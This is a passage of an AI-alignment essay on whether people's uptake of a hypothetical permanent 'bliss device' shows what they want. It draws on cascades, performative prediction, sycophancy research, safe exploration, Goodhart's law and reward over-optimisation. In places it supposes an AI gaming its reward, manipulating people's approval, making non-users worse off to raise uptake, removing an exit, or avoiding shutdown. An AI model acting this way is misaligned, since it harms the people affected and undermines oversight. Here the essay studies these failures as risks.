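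Cascades are also fragile. One new piece of public evidence can make the next person think again, even if it is no better than a single person's hunch. A candid report of one bad outcome might therefore halt a rush to join, but if the device is permanent, the report would come too late for those who have already joined.

Some conditions prevent wrong cascades altogether. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) notes that they don't form if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be, since somebody eventually arrives with evidence strong enough to outweigh the crowd. It also mentions using the first few people as "guinea pigs" who must follow their own signals. Finer choices can help too, but a permanent device allows only a yes or a no. If people could instead choose their weekly hours on the device, a doubtful person might copy her friends but choose fewer hours, and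 the AI could learn from the difference.

### When the AI's recommendation causes the uptake

So far the AI has only watched. Suppose it now makes a public recommendation that is right 71% of the time, slightly more often than a private hunch. Ann should follow the recommendation even if it contradicts her hunch, and so should everyone after her. The crowd is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. The AI sees that everyone took its advice, but their choices contain no information beyond its own opinion.

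A forecast can have a similar effect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. In their example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the data shift, developers usually retrain the model, and Perdomo and colleagues write one round of retraining as

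$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ is the data people produce while it is in use, and $\ell$ is the prediction error. The new model is the one that best fits behaviour the old model helped to cause.

Suppose 20% of people would join the bliss device if the AI said nothing, and every point in its published forecast persuades another 0.6% of people to join. If the AI forecasts 20%, then 32% join. It retrains and forecasts 32%, and about 39% join. In the next round about 44% join, and uptake eventually settles at 50%. The forecast is then exactly right, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call a model in this position performatively stable. Yet 30 of those 50 points came from the forecast, and no one could tell this from the AI's error rate.

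An AI that chose its forecasts to minimise its eventual error might even make people more uniform, which could improve its accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The stable prediction is more extreme than the coin's natural bias, and the prediction with the lowest error is more extreme still, because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

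Later work suggests that stable points are easy to reach but may be bad outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero reaches performative stability. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for a stable point find one with the highest error that any model could cause. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can shape people's behaviour while making predictions that no efficient test could distinguish from the real outcomes. Accurate forecasts of demand for the device are therefore poor evidence that people wanted it before the forecasts were made.

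Recommendations can also change how much a person wants something. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give each user a level of interest μ in each item. The chance that she clicks on the item is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, and her response then changes her interest:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \mu_t + \delta & \text{if she clicks} \\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{if she does not} \end{cases}$$

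If δ is positive and μ is zero, she is equally likely to click or not. Once a few chance clicks have raised μ to 1, she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest tends to keep rising. If μ falls to −1 instead, she clicks 27% of the time, and her interest tends to keep falling. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, her interest rises or falls without limit if the system keeps showing her the item. Two people who were equally undecided about the bliss device could become an enthusiast and a firm opponent, mostly by luck.

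A more accurate AI can make this worse. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, systems with exact information about users' interests pushed those interests to extremes faster than systems that were still learning them, and choosing items at random was slowest. They suggest limiting how often the system shows any one item and continually adding new ones. The users were simulated, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that studies of real platforms conflict. One study of Facebook found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to narrow what they read. Still, if someone accepts the bliss device after an AI has offered it every week for a year, that is weaker evidence that she wants the state than if she had accepted the first offer.

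### Paying to stay, and paying for everyone to leave

People can also join something they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with TikTok and Instagram. They offered US college students money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, with a real chance that the students' choices would take effect. They then asked the students about a larger study in which the other participants at their university would deactivate too.

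| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they needed to quit if the others had also been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone, themselves included, to quit | $24 | $6 |

The last row supports the conclusion that the apps made users worse off, but an AI that looked only at the first row would conclude that they made users much better off. The last row doesn't just reflect a few people with extreme views, because 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to quit. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked these users why they still used the apps, the most common reason was fear of missing out. The Hamilton Project, a US policy research group, reports that the TikTok average rises from $24 to $43 when it includes students who didn't use the app.

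The two kinds of question compare use with different alternatives. Someone's choice to join shows that she prefers being on the device to being off it while her friends are on it, but not that she prefers it to a world without the device. Suppose life in a world without the device is worth 0 to her. Once most people are on it, using it is worth −2, but staying off is worth −5 because there is hardly anyone left to talk to. Joining is then better by 3, so she and everyone else in her position join. The AI sees people consistently choose the device even though they are all worse off because of it.

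To check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone use, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps. Students still valued the map apps when they considered everyone losing them, so a popular product need not be a trap. The social media results are limited because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

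Bursztyn and colleagues add that a company can profit by making life worse for people who don't buy its product. Their example is the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone, which make it obvious who doesn't own one. An AI whose reward rises with uptake would have the same incentive. It could get people onto the bliss device without force by moving concerts, jobs and friendships to places where only users felt at home.

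### What chatbot users approve of

User approval can affect both an AI's training and the decision to release it, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The small trial before launch measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem also helped the update pass. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

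More recent experiments suggest why users might approve of something that doesn't serve them well. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. Given a choice of response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Over three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people became almost as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they grew less satisfied with their real-world interactions. The bliss device could also become harder to refuse in this way, since a person might keep choosing it partly because using it had made ordinary company seem dull.

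Preferences for AI companions can change within a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that were more or less eager to form a relationship. After the first conversation, people rated the eager chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about conversations ending, and those with the eager chatbots became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Their psychological and social health did not measurably improve. This looks like a mild case of wanting something more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings developers usually train on overestimate long-term approval.

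*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. People who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later, and they used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, apparently because heavier users spent less time with other people. The associations were small, and the study can't rule out that people turned to the chatbots because they were already unhappy. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

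Ratings can also depend on when people give them. In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations that could distort users' judgement or actions received more thumbs-up than the average conversation. When users seemed to have acted on distorted value judgements or advice, they gave ratings well below average. An AI that collected ratings only at the moment of use would mainly record approval.

### Choices by people who are still finding out

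Someone who starts using the bliss device may not yet prefer it. She may be trying it to find out whether she likes it, as someone might sample several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An AI that assumes people already know what they want would misread those early choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can still infer from them, and the answer depends on how the person learns.

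She may make mistakes at first but learn well enough that her average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then simply assume that her latest choice is the best one. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss from following this rule is at most 1 more than her own total loss while learning. If she tries the device for a week, goes back to ordinary life and stays there, the AI will soon conclude, correctly, that she prefers ordinary life.

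The AI can't learn how strongly a person prefers the device. Someone who chooses it every day would behave the same way whether ordinary life were worthless to her or just as good. The paper proves that a learner of this kind has no method that can reliably tell such cases apart. This matters if the AI has to weigh her preference against any loss to her children or the risk that the device will harm someone else.

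The AI can learn more if she is less consistent. Suppose she picks each option with a probability that rises exponentially with how good she currently thinks it is, and her estimates gradually approach the truth. How often she picks each option then indicates how much better one is than the other:

$$R(\text{device}) - R(\text{ordinary life}) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{\text{share of days on the device}}{\text{share of days off it}}$$

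Here β measures how reliably a user picks the better option. Someone who uses the device on 95% of days prefers it about three times as strongly as someone with the same β who uses it on 73% of days. A user's occasional days off make it possible to estimate how strongly she prefers the device.

Both results require her to choose many times, experience the true reward each time, and keep the same underlying preferences. A mild device that people can switch on and off might meet these conditions. If the device changes what she values, the AI may be watching her learn to want it rather than discover that she always did. If the device is permanent, she chooses only once, when she knows least about it.

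### When uptake is good evidence

Uptake can be informative if people choose independently. Suppose ten people with the same 70% hunches decide in private, and seven of them join. The three refusals cancel three of the acceptances, and the remaining four raise the probability that the device is good from 50% to about 97%. This is much stronger evidence than when all ten join after watching one another, which gave a probability of 75%.

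An AI could try to preserve some of this independence by keeping uptake figures private and making no recommendation to a random sample of people. In the forecasting example, 20% of the sample would join, compared with 50% of everyone else, and the difference would show how much uptake the AI had caused. People in the sample would still hear about the device from friends, so comparing whole towns might work better than comparing individuals. The AI would also have to use the 20% figure, even though the 50% figure makes the state look more popular.

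It is harder to limit what people lose by refusing, but the AI can measure it. It could compare uptake where few people use the device with uptake where most do. If people join mainly after their friends have, they may be avoiding isolation, although they may also have learned something from their friends. To separate these explanations, the AI could borrow the social media study's question and ask people, before they join, whether they would prefer that nobody had the device. If most of those about to join would pay to have it withdrawn, their joining shouldn't count in the device's favour.

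Departures are also evidence of what people want, if leaving is easy and the AI counts them. Of the 439 Character.AI users who completed the second survey, 108 had stopped using the service, which a running total of sign-ups would not show. Nobody can stop using a permanent device, so the number of users can only grow, even if all of them would have stopped after a week given the choice.

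## Does a good mild version vouch for an extreme one?

Since nobody can leave a permanent device, a careful AI would start with something milder. Suppose it offers a weak version of the bliss device, which volunteers use for an hour each evening and can switch off. They enjoy it, keep up their work and friendships, and still recommend it after a month without it. This is good evidence about the weak version, but the version the AI finally promotes could differ from it in at least five ways:

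| | Mild version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | A pleasant lift | The strongest bliss a brain can sustain |
| Duration | An hour each evening | The rest of a person's life |
| Reversibility | The effects fade overnight | No way back |
| Share of the population | A few hundred people | Nearly everyone |
| Optimisation | The first design that worked | The best-rated of a million designs |

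It is easy to overlook the share of the population using the device. While a few hundred people use it, everyone else still grows food and runs hospitals. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) judge an AI's effects against a baseline in which nobody deploys the AI and people carry on improving their world. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things slightly below this baseline, whereas a catastrophe undoes much of what human activity has achieved. If everyone were on the device and nobody maintained anything, the result could be a catastrophe in this sense, and a small trial would not reveal it.

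### How far a good result reaches

The simplest reason to extrapolate is that similar versions should have similar value. Suppose the AI knows that the device's value *V* changes by at most *L* for each unit of dose, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. A result at dose *d* then sets a minimum for every other dose *d′*:

$$V(d') \ge V(d) - L\,|d' - d|$$

Say *L* is 0.5 and a trial at dose 1 gives a value of 0.6, with ordinary life at zero as before. The value can't fall to zero before dose 1 + 0.6/0.5 = 2.2. Doses up to 2.2 are therefore in the AI's trusted region, the set of options close enough to tested ones that the AI treats them as safe. If it tests dose 2 and gets an honest result of 0.7, the region extends to 2 + 0.7/0.5 = 3.4.

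Dose 100 is still far outside the region, but small steps can reach it. If each new trial takes place at the edge of the region and gives 0.7, it moves the edge by 1.4, and 69 more trials bring the edge to dose 100. The result at dose 1 is almost no evidence about dose 100 and only justifies the next trial. If *L* is right and all the results are reported honestly, this is fine, and the AI has found a very strong dose that is good for people.

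Engineers use an algorithm called SafeOpt to tune robots and other machines in this way. As *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) explains, it starts from settings that the engineers know are safe and keeps upper and lower confidence limits on how well each setting performs. In a simplified form, the safe set after round *t* is

$$S_t = \{x : \ell_t(x') - L\,\|x - x'\| \ge h \ \text{ for some } x' \in S_{t-1}\}$$

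where $\ell_t$ is the lower limit and *h* is the worst acceptable performance. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes repeating this step until the set stops growing, which gives the largest safe set reachable from the starting point. The algorithm can't cross a dangerous gap. If doses 5 to 8 were harmful and dose 9 were wonderful, it would stop short of 5 and never find out about 9.

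SafeOpt also expands in every direction, including some already known to be worse, according to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024). The paper's method expands only towards settings that might be the best. This would spare volunteers some pointless trials of the bliss device, but it would concentrate the trials on whichever extremes looked most promising.

### When the guarantee fails

All of this depends on *L*. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) found that even engineers often lack a sound basis for SafeOpt's safety guarantee. Every implementation they knew of replaced the theory's margin of error with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, and so lost the guarantee. Calculating the theory's margin requires a limit on how rough the unknown function is, and they know of no way to derive that limit from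 ordinary engineering knowledge. When they supplied a wrong limit in simulations, the algorithm tried significantly more unsafe settings.

The safety of their alternative depends only on a known *L* and a limit on measurement noise. An engineer can sometimes work out *L* from physics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that estimating *L* from data is about as hard as estimating the other kind of roughness. It also cites a finding that a function fitted to the data is smoother than the true one, so the fit underestimates roughness, which is the dangerous error.

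We have no physical law from which to derive *L* for permanent bliss. Suppose that above dose 3.5 the device destroys the capacity to enjoy anything else, and its value drops from 0.7 to −5. Every trial up to dose 3.4 would still fit *L* = 0.5. After a result of 0.7 at dose 3.4, the AI would trust doses up to 4.8, so its next volunteers could receive doses well above 3.5.

The guarantee can fail even with the right *L* if reports become less reliable as the dose rises. Suppose the true value falls by 0.2 for each unit above dose 2, but the device distorts users' reports so gradually that they stay at 0.7. The true value reaches zero at dose 5.5 and −0.9 at dose 10, yet the AI keeps raising the dose. An AI that allowed for errors of up to 0.2 per unit would take shorter and shorter steps and never pass dose 5.5. But it could learn that figure only from a measure of value that the dose doesn't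 affect.

### An agent that can abstain

Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor to ask but can always decline to act, in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, the agent meets a new case. If it abstains, its reward is zero and it learns nothing. If it commits to a policy it learned earlier, it can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. Committing gives a positive reward in the most familiar case, and that reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance from that case.

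They prove two impossibility results. The first applies when cases vary so widely that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite. For some reward functions, an agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret, so it needs to check how strange a case is before trying anything. The second is that caution can prevent learning altogether. Suppose the agent will meet *T* cases, all at distance *T*, and committing earns either 1 every time or 1 − *LT* every time. One attempt would show which but might lose nearly *LT*, while never trying might forgo a total of *T*, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per case will shrink to zero. An AI that could test only the extreme version of the bliss device would be in the same position.

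When some cases are closer, their algorithm does better. It trusts a region of radius ln *T* around the familiar case and divides it into small cells. It commits in each cell until the results show that the cell is harmful, and it abstains everywhere outside the region. If the cases come independently from a fixed distribution, its expected total regret has two parts. The first comes from mistakes inside the region. Apart from constants and logarithms, it grows no faster than

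$$T^{\,1-1/(n+2)}$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions. The second comes from good cases outside the region that the agent passes up. It is at most *T* times the share of cases that fall there, and that share shrinks as the region grows. Both parts grow more slowly than *T*, so the average regret shrinks to zero. But with dose as the only dimension, the exponent on *T* is 2/3, and with all five dimensions from the table it is 6/7, which means much slower learning.

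The radius is about 6.9 for a thousand decisions and 13.8 for a million. To include a version 30 units away, the agent would need to expect about ten trillion decisions. The region grows with the number of decisions ahead, regardless of the results, so it wouldn't expand even if a thousand volunteers at its edge were delighted. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in a cell could justify expanding the region around it, but they leave this for future work. SafeOpt already expands this way, so the trial loop could lead it step by step to an extreme.

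SafeOpt is stricter in another respect: it tries only settings it estimates to be safe. Liaw and Plaut's agent will try anything inside its region because a mistake there is tolerable. With *L* at 0.5 and a million decisions, the agent could lose almost 7 from one mistake near the edge, seven times the most it can gain from a success. They acknowledge that a long enough run of later successes makes up for any loss in their model. Successes with other people would not make up for one person's permanent misery.

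### Why the best-rated version may be the worst

So far the AI has moved from one version to a neighbouring one. It might instead search through a huge number of designs for the one that people rate highest. Suppose one design in 10,000 has a flaw that makes users give it full marks even though it is bad for them, and no sound design ever gets full marks. The chance that the AI ends up with a flawed design depends on how many it compares:

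| Designs compared | Chance that the top-rated one is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

A trial of the first design that worked would almost certainly turn out well, and would reveal nothing about the winner of the search.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. In the regressional form, the measure equals the true value plus random noise, so the top scorer is partly lucky. If value and noise both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, a design that scores +6 has an expected value of only +3, but choosing the top scorer is still the right decision.

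In the extremal form, which is worse, the measure takes an extreme value only in conditions very unlike those in which people checked it. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose the device's true value at dose *d* is *d* − 0.05*d*². At dose 1 this is 0.95, and a straight line fits the early trials well. At dose 20 the value is zero, and at dose 30 it is −15, though the line predicts +30. The other cause is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

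The harm a search does also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that bell-curve errors have only a weak effect. But if huge errors are more common than hugely valuable options, higher scores eventually go with lower value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews this result and also describes the opposite case, in which optimisation stays useful because great value is more common than great error. The bliss device is probably one of the bad cases, because a device that acts on people's judgement is likely to cause rare but enormous errors.

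Random extremes are much less dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare two humanoid robots, only one of which is competent enough to cause a catastrophe. The first runs an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there. The second is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary reward, so it may rearrange the world into something people would not recognise.

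They prove that, under certain conditions, a reward function is safe for a highly capable agent only if it contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is the opposite of smoothness. A second version sorts outcomes into groups, with equal value inside a group and no connection between groups. The mild trial would then settle the value of permanent bliss if mild and permanent bliss were in the same group, and would be irrelevant if they weren't. The theorem can't show which is true.

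Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which is that even a reward function with very little information can improve on the starting point if something limits how hard the agent optimises.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Language models allow researchers to measure where that limit lies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one large reward model play the part of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then picked, from *n* answers, the one that a small model rated highest. The large model's score first rose and then fell as *n* grew, following the curve

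$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the small model and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far behaviour has moved from where it started. The true gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain is 1 at *d* = 2, zero at *d* = 4 and −3 at *d* = 6. Someone who stopped checking at *d* = 2 would have seen nothing but improvement.

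Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. So extrapolation can work well, but they could fit their formula to the large model's scores, while the bliss trials have only the reports.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much further a system can safely go with more data. They trained models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain over the starting behaviour satisfies

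$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. The experiments matched the predicted dependence on *M* closely. Because of the logarithm and the square root, doubling the gain takes roughly the fourth power of the data, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion. Once *K* exceeds about ln(*pM*), harder optimisation risks making things worse. If the bliss trials behaved similarly, even a vast number of honest reports on mild versions would justify only slightly harder optimisation.

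*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the problem in systems trained with and without a separate reward model, and in those that only select among finished answers. Sometimes there is no early improvement. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models trained for legal reasoning, the measured reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

But over-optimisation isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a measure that overrates everything by the same amount still ranks the best option first, however hard a system optimises it. Other imperfect measures can lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. The outcome depends on whether the errors are largest for the options that optimisation favours.

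### Measures of happiness that come apart

Even with honest reports and no search, people may disagree about what the extreme version should be good at. Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), by Scott Alexander, notes that surveys rank different groups happiest depending on how they measure happiness. Scandinavians rate their lives highest, Latin Americans report the most positive emotion, and Africans find the most meaning. All the measures give the same ranking in ordinary comparisons, such as a millionaire with a loving family against a prisoner in chronic pain, so people can learn the word "happiness" without settling which measure it refers to.

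Alexander compares moral standards to the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines, which share a track for many stops and then split towards opposite ends of the map. Turning the universe into nervous tissue that feels euphoria might be ideal by one standard and abominable by another, even though theft is wrong and charity is good by both. A mild bliss device is good by both standards, because its users feel better and their lives go at least as well as before. Its success therefore doesn't show which standard people wanted to follow.

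One reply, *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, argues that positive emotion and meaning conflict even in ordinary life, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. It calls the conflict perfect, which is hard to reconcile with the millionaire and the prisoner. A weaker version of the claim could be true, and that would help the AI, because even a mild trial might then show people gaining pleasure and losing meaning.

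An AI could look for such splits. On AXRP, Stuart Armstrong describes a system that learned from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. It then gained the ability to change the words, so a frowning face could have "happy" written on it. In Armstrong's approach to concept extrapolation, the AI notices that two features have separated and generates several candidate rewards, here one for the smile and one for the word. The candidates worth considering depend on which features separate in the new data, and people don't have to label that data first.

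This suggests a better use for mild trials than asking whether people liked them. If a few users feel better but see their friends less, the AI has learned that the device can separate pleasure from friendship, and it can ask people about the difference before anyone takes a stronger dose. But it can only do so if it notices the difference. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a video-game agent that collected a coin about 95% of the time in training, when the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations were no better than asking at random when used to decide when this agent should ask for help.

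### Two drug trials

Drug developers also work up from small doses, and two of their trials went badly wrong. In March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. The dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, a 500th of what monkeys had tolerated without apparent harm. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes the men began to have a severe immune reaction, and all six developed multiple organ failure. They all survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Ganesh Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated the men, described the cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year.

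Scientists later found that some human immune cells carry the antibody's target while the same cells in those monkeys don't. The 500-fold margin gave little protection because it depended on the two species responding in the same way. A later Russian trial of the antibody started at a thousandth of the London dose and caused no such reaction.

The second case is closer to the trial loop because the reassuring results came from people. By January 2016, 84 volunteers in Rennes, France, had taken BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug that acts on the body's cannabis-like signalling system, and none had been seriously harmed. Some had taken a single dose of up to 100 mg, and others up to 20 mg a day for ten days. Six more then started on 50 mg a day. One fell ill on the fifth day, and the other five took another dose the next morning. The first man died a week later, and four of the others developed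 neurological symptoms.

Nobody had tested the new regimen's combination of intensity and duration, though each looked safe on its own. The daily dose was half the largest single dose tested, and the men fell ill within the ten days that earlier volunteers had completed. But by the fifth day the man who died had taken 250 mg in total, while earlier volunteers on repeated doses had taken at most 200 mg. An AI could make the same mistake by treating intense bliss for a year as familiar after testing only intense bliss for an hour and mild bliss for a year.

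European regulators changed their guidance after each disaster. In 2007 they told developers of high-risk drugs to base the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, and to leave time between dosing the first volunteers. In 2017 they extended the guidance to later stages with repeated doses, and asked developers to justify their maximum dose, set rules for stopping, and review the results of each stage before starting the next.

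### What stepwise testing needs

Such disasters are rare. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2015 that none of the 11,028 people who took a study drug in 394 early Pfizer trials had died. An AI that refused to extrapolate at all would reject the method behind most modern medicines. If small steps usually work for drugs, it is reasonable to ask why bliss should be different.

They work for drugs partly because doctors can recognise the harm. Organ failure shows up in blood tests whatever the patient thinks of the treatment, whereas the worst effect of a bliss device might look like contentment. The harm also has to appear before the next step. Ten minutes between volunteers was far too short for a reaction that took up to 90 minutes to begin. If the damage from bliss took five years to show, the 69 further trials needed to reach dose 100 would take 345 years, and an AI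 that ran them faster would be starting each trial before it could know whether the last one had caused damage.

Testing in steps also requires people who can come off the device and describe it. Researchers could lengthen the stays from a day to a month to a year and question users after each one, but a permanent stay would leave no former users to question.

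## Which safeguards keep their force as data accumulates?

Researchers can question former users only if people keep coming off the device, which is hard to guarantee if the AI can drop that requirement once the reports look good. Much of the caution described so far could disappear as good reports accumulate. A penalty for variance shrinks as the variance does, and people's other preferences can outweigh even Armstrong's default against strange situations. A fixed rule, such as "Nobody may stay on the device for more than a year", stays equally strict however certain the AI becomes about what people want.

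One way to test a safeguard is to ask whether the AI would set it aside if every report from the device were favourable.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a standard argument for delaying an irreversible step, which dates to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving it later, but preserving it now leaves both choices open. If the owner will soon know more about what the forest is worth, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of averages leaves out.

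Suppose the bliss device is permanent and life has two periods. A good device is worth +5 in each period and a bad one −5, and the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good. Enrolling people now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 on average. If the AI will learn the truth after the first period, it can wait and enrol people only if the device is good, which is worth 0.6 × 5 = +3 on average. So it should wait, even though enrolling now has a positive average value.

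Traeger (2013), in *What’s the Option?*, separates the value of learning from the value of merely being able to act later. Here an AI that waited without learning anything could still enrol people in the second period, for an average of +1. Learning supplies the other 2. If *p* is the probability that the device is good, and it is at least one half, learning is worth 5(1 − *p*):

| Probability that the device is good | Enrol now | Wait and learn | Part due to learning |
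|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +2.0 | +3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.67 | +3.3 | +3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.93 | +8.7 | +4.7 | 0.3 |
| 1.00 | +10.0 | +5.0 | 0 |

If a single satisfied volunteer's report multiplies the odds by 9.5, as before, the AI moves from the top row to the third and stops waiting. Favourable reports can therefore switch this safeguard off.

It can also stop applying while the AI is still unsure. The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the ignorance. Suppose the reports come through a tampered channel and the AI's confidence has stuck at 75%. Enrolling people now is worth +5 and waiting only +2.5, so the AI goes ahead with a one-in-four chance of doing permanent harm. Delay also has a downside, since people who die in the meantime never get the bliss.

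The AI also has a reason to build an exit, by the same arithmetic. If people could leave a bad device after the first period, enrolling them now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = +4, which is more than either waiting or using the permanent version. But the exit adds 5(1 − *p*) to the value of the permanent device, so it also becomes worthless to an AI that is sure the device is good. Such an AI might remove the exit to save money.

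### Penalties for lost options

Some researchers penalise an AI for closing off possibilities, whatever it believes about their value. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β times the following quantity from the agent's reward:

$$d(x;b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(b;s)-R(x;s),\,0\big)$$

Here *x* is the present situation, *b* is a baseline and *N* is the number of possible states. *R*(*x*;*s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to state *s*, on a scale from 0 (it can never get there) to 1 (it is already there). The penalty is the average loss of access across all states, relative to the baseline.

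Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of side goals:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*Q<sub>i</sub>* is how well the agent could achieve side goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Gains in ability count against the agent as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent could increase its future ability by avoiding shutdown, without penalty.

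Neither penalty contains a posterior, and both worked well in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to move a box to reach its goal. A cruder penalty checked only whether the agent could restore the starting position. Any push incurred the maximum penalty, so the agent pushed the box into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route and left the box movable. Turner and colleagues tested their method in five such worlds. The full version avoided the side effect in all five, while an ordinary learner wedged a crate in a corner and bumped into a person. The method used random side goals, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

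The choice of baseline matters a great deal:

| What the agent compares its effects with | What went wrong | What might go wrong with the bliss device |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | It took sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it | The AI stops people from trying the device by their own choice |
| A world where it never acted | It earned a reward for rescuing a vase, then put the vase back to break | The AI earns a reward for helping a user quit, then puts her back on |
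| Doing nothing at this one step | Nothing in these tests, but it would ignore any harm that inaction would also cause | The AI freely promotes the device to anyone about to join anyway |

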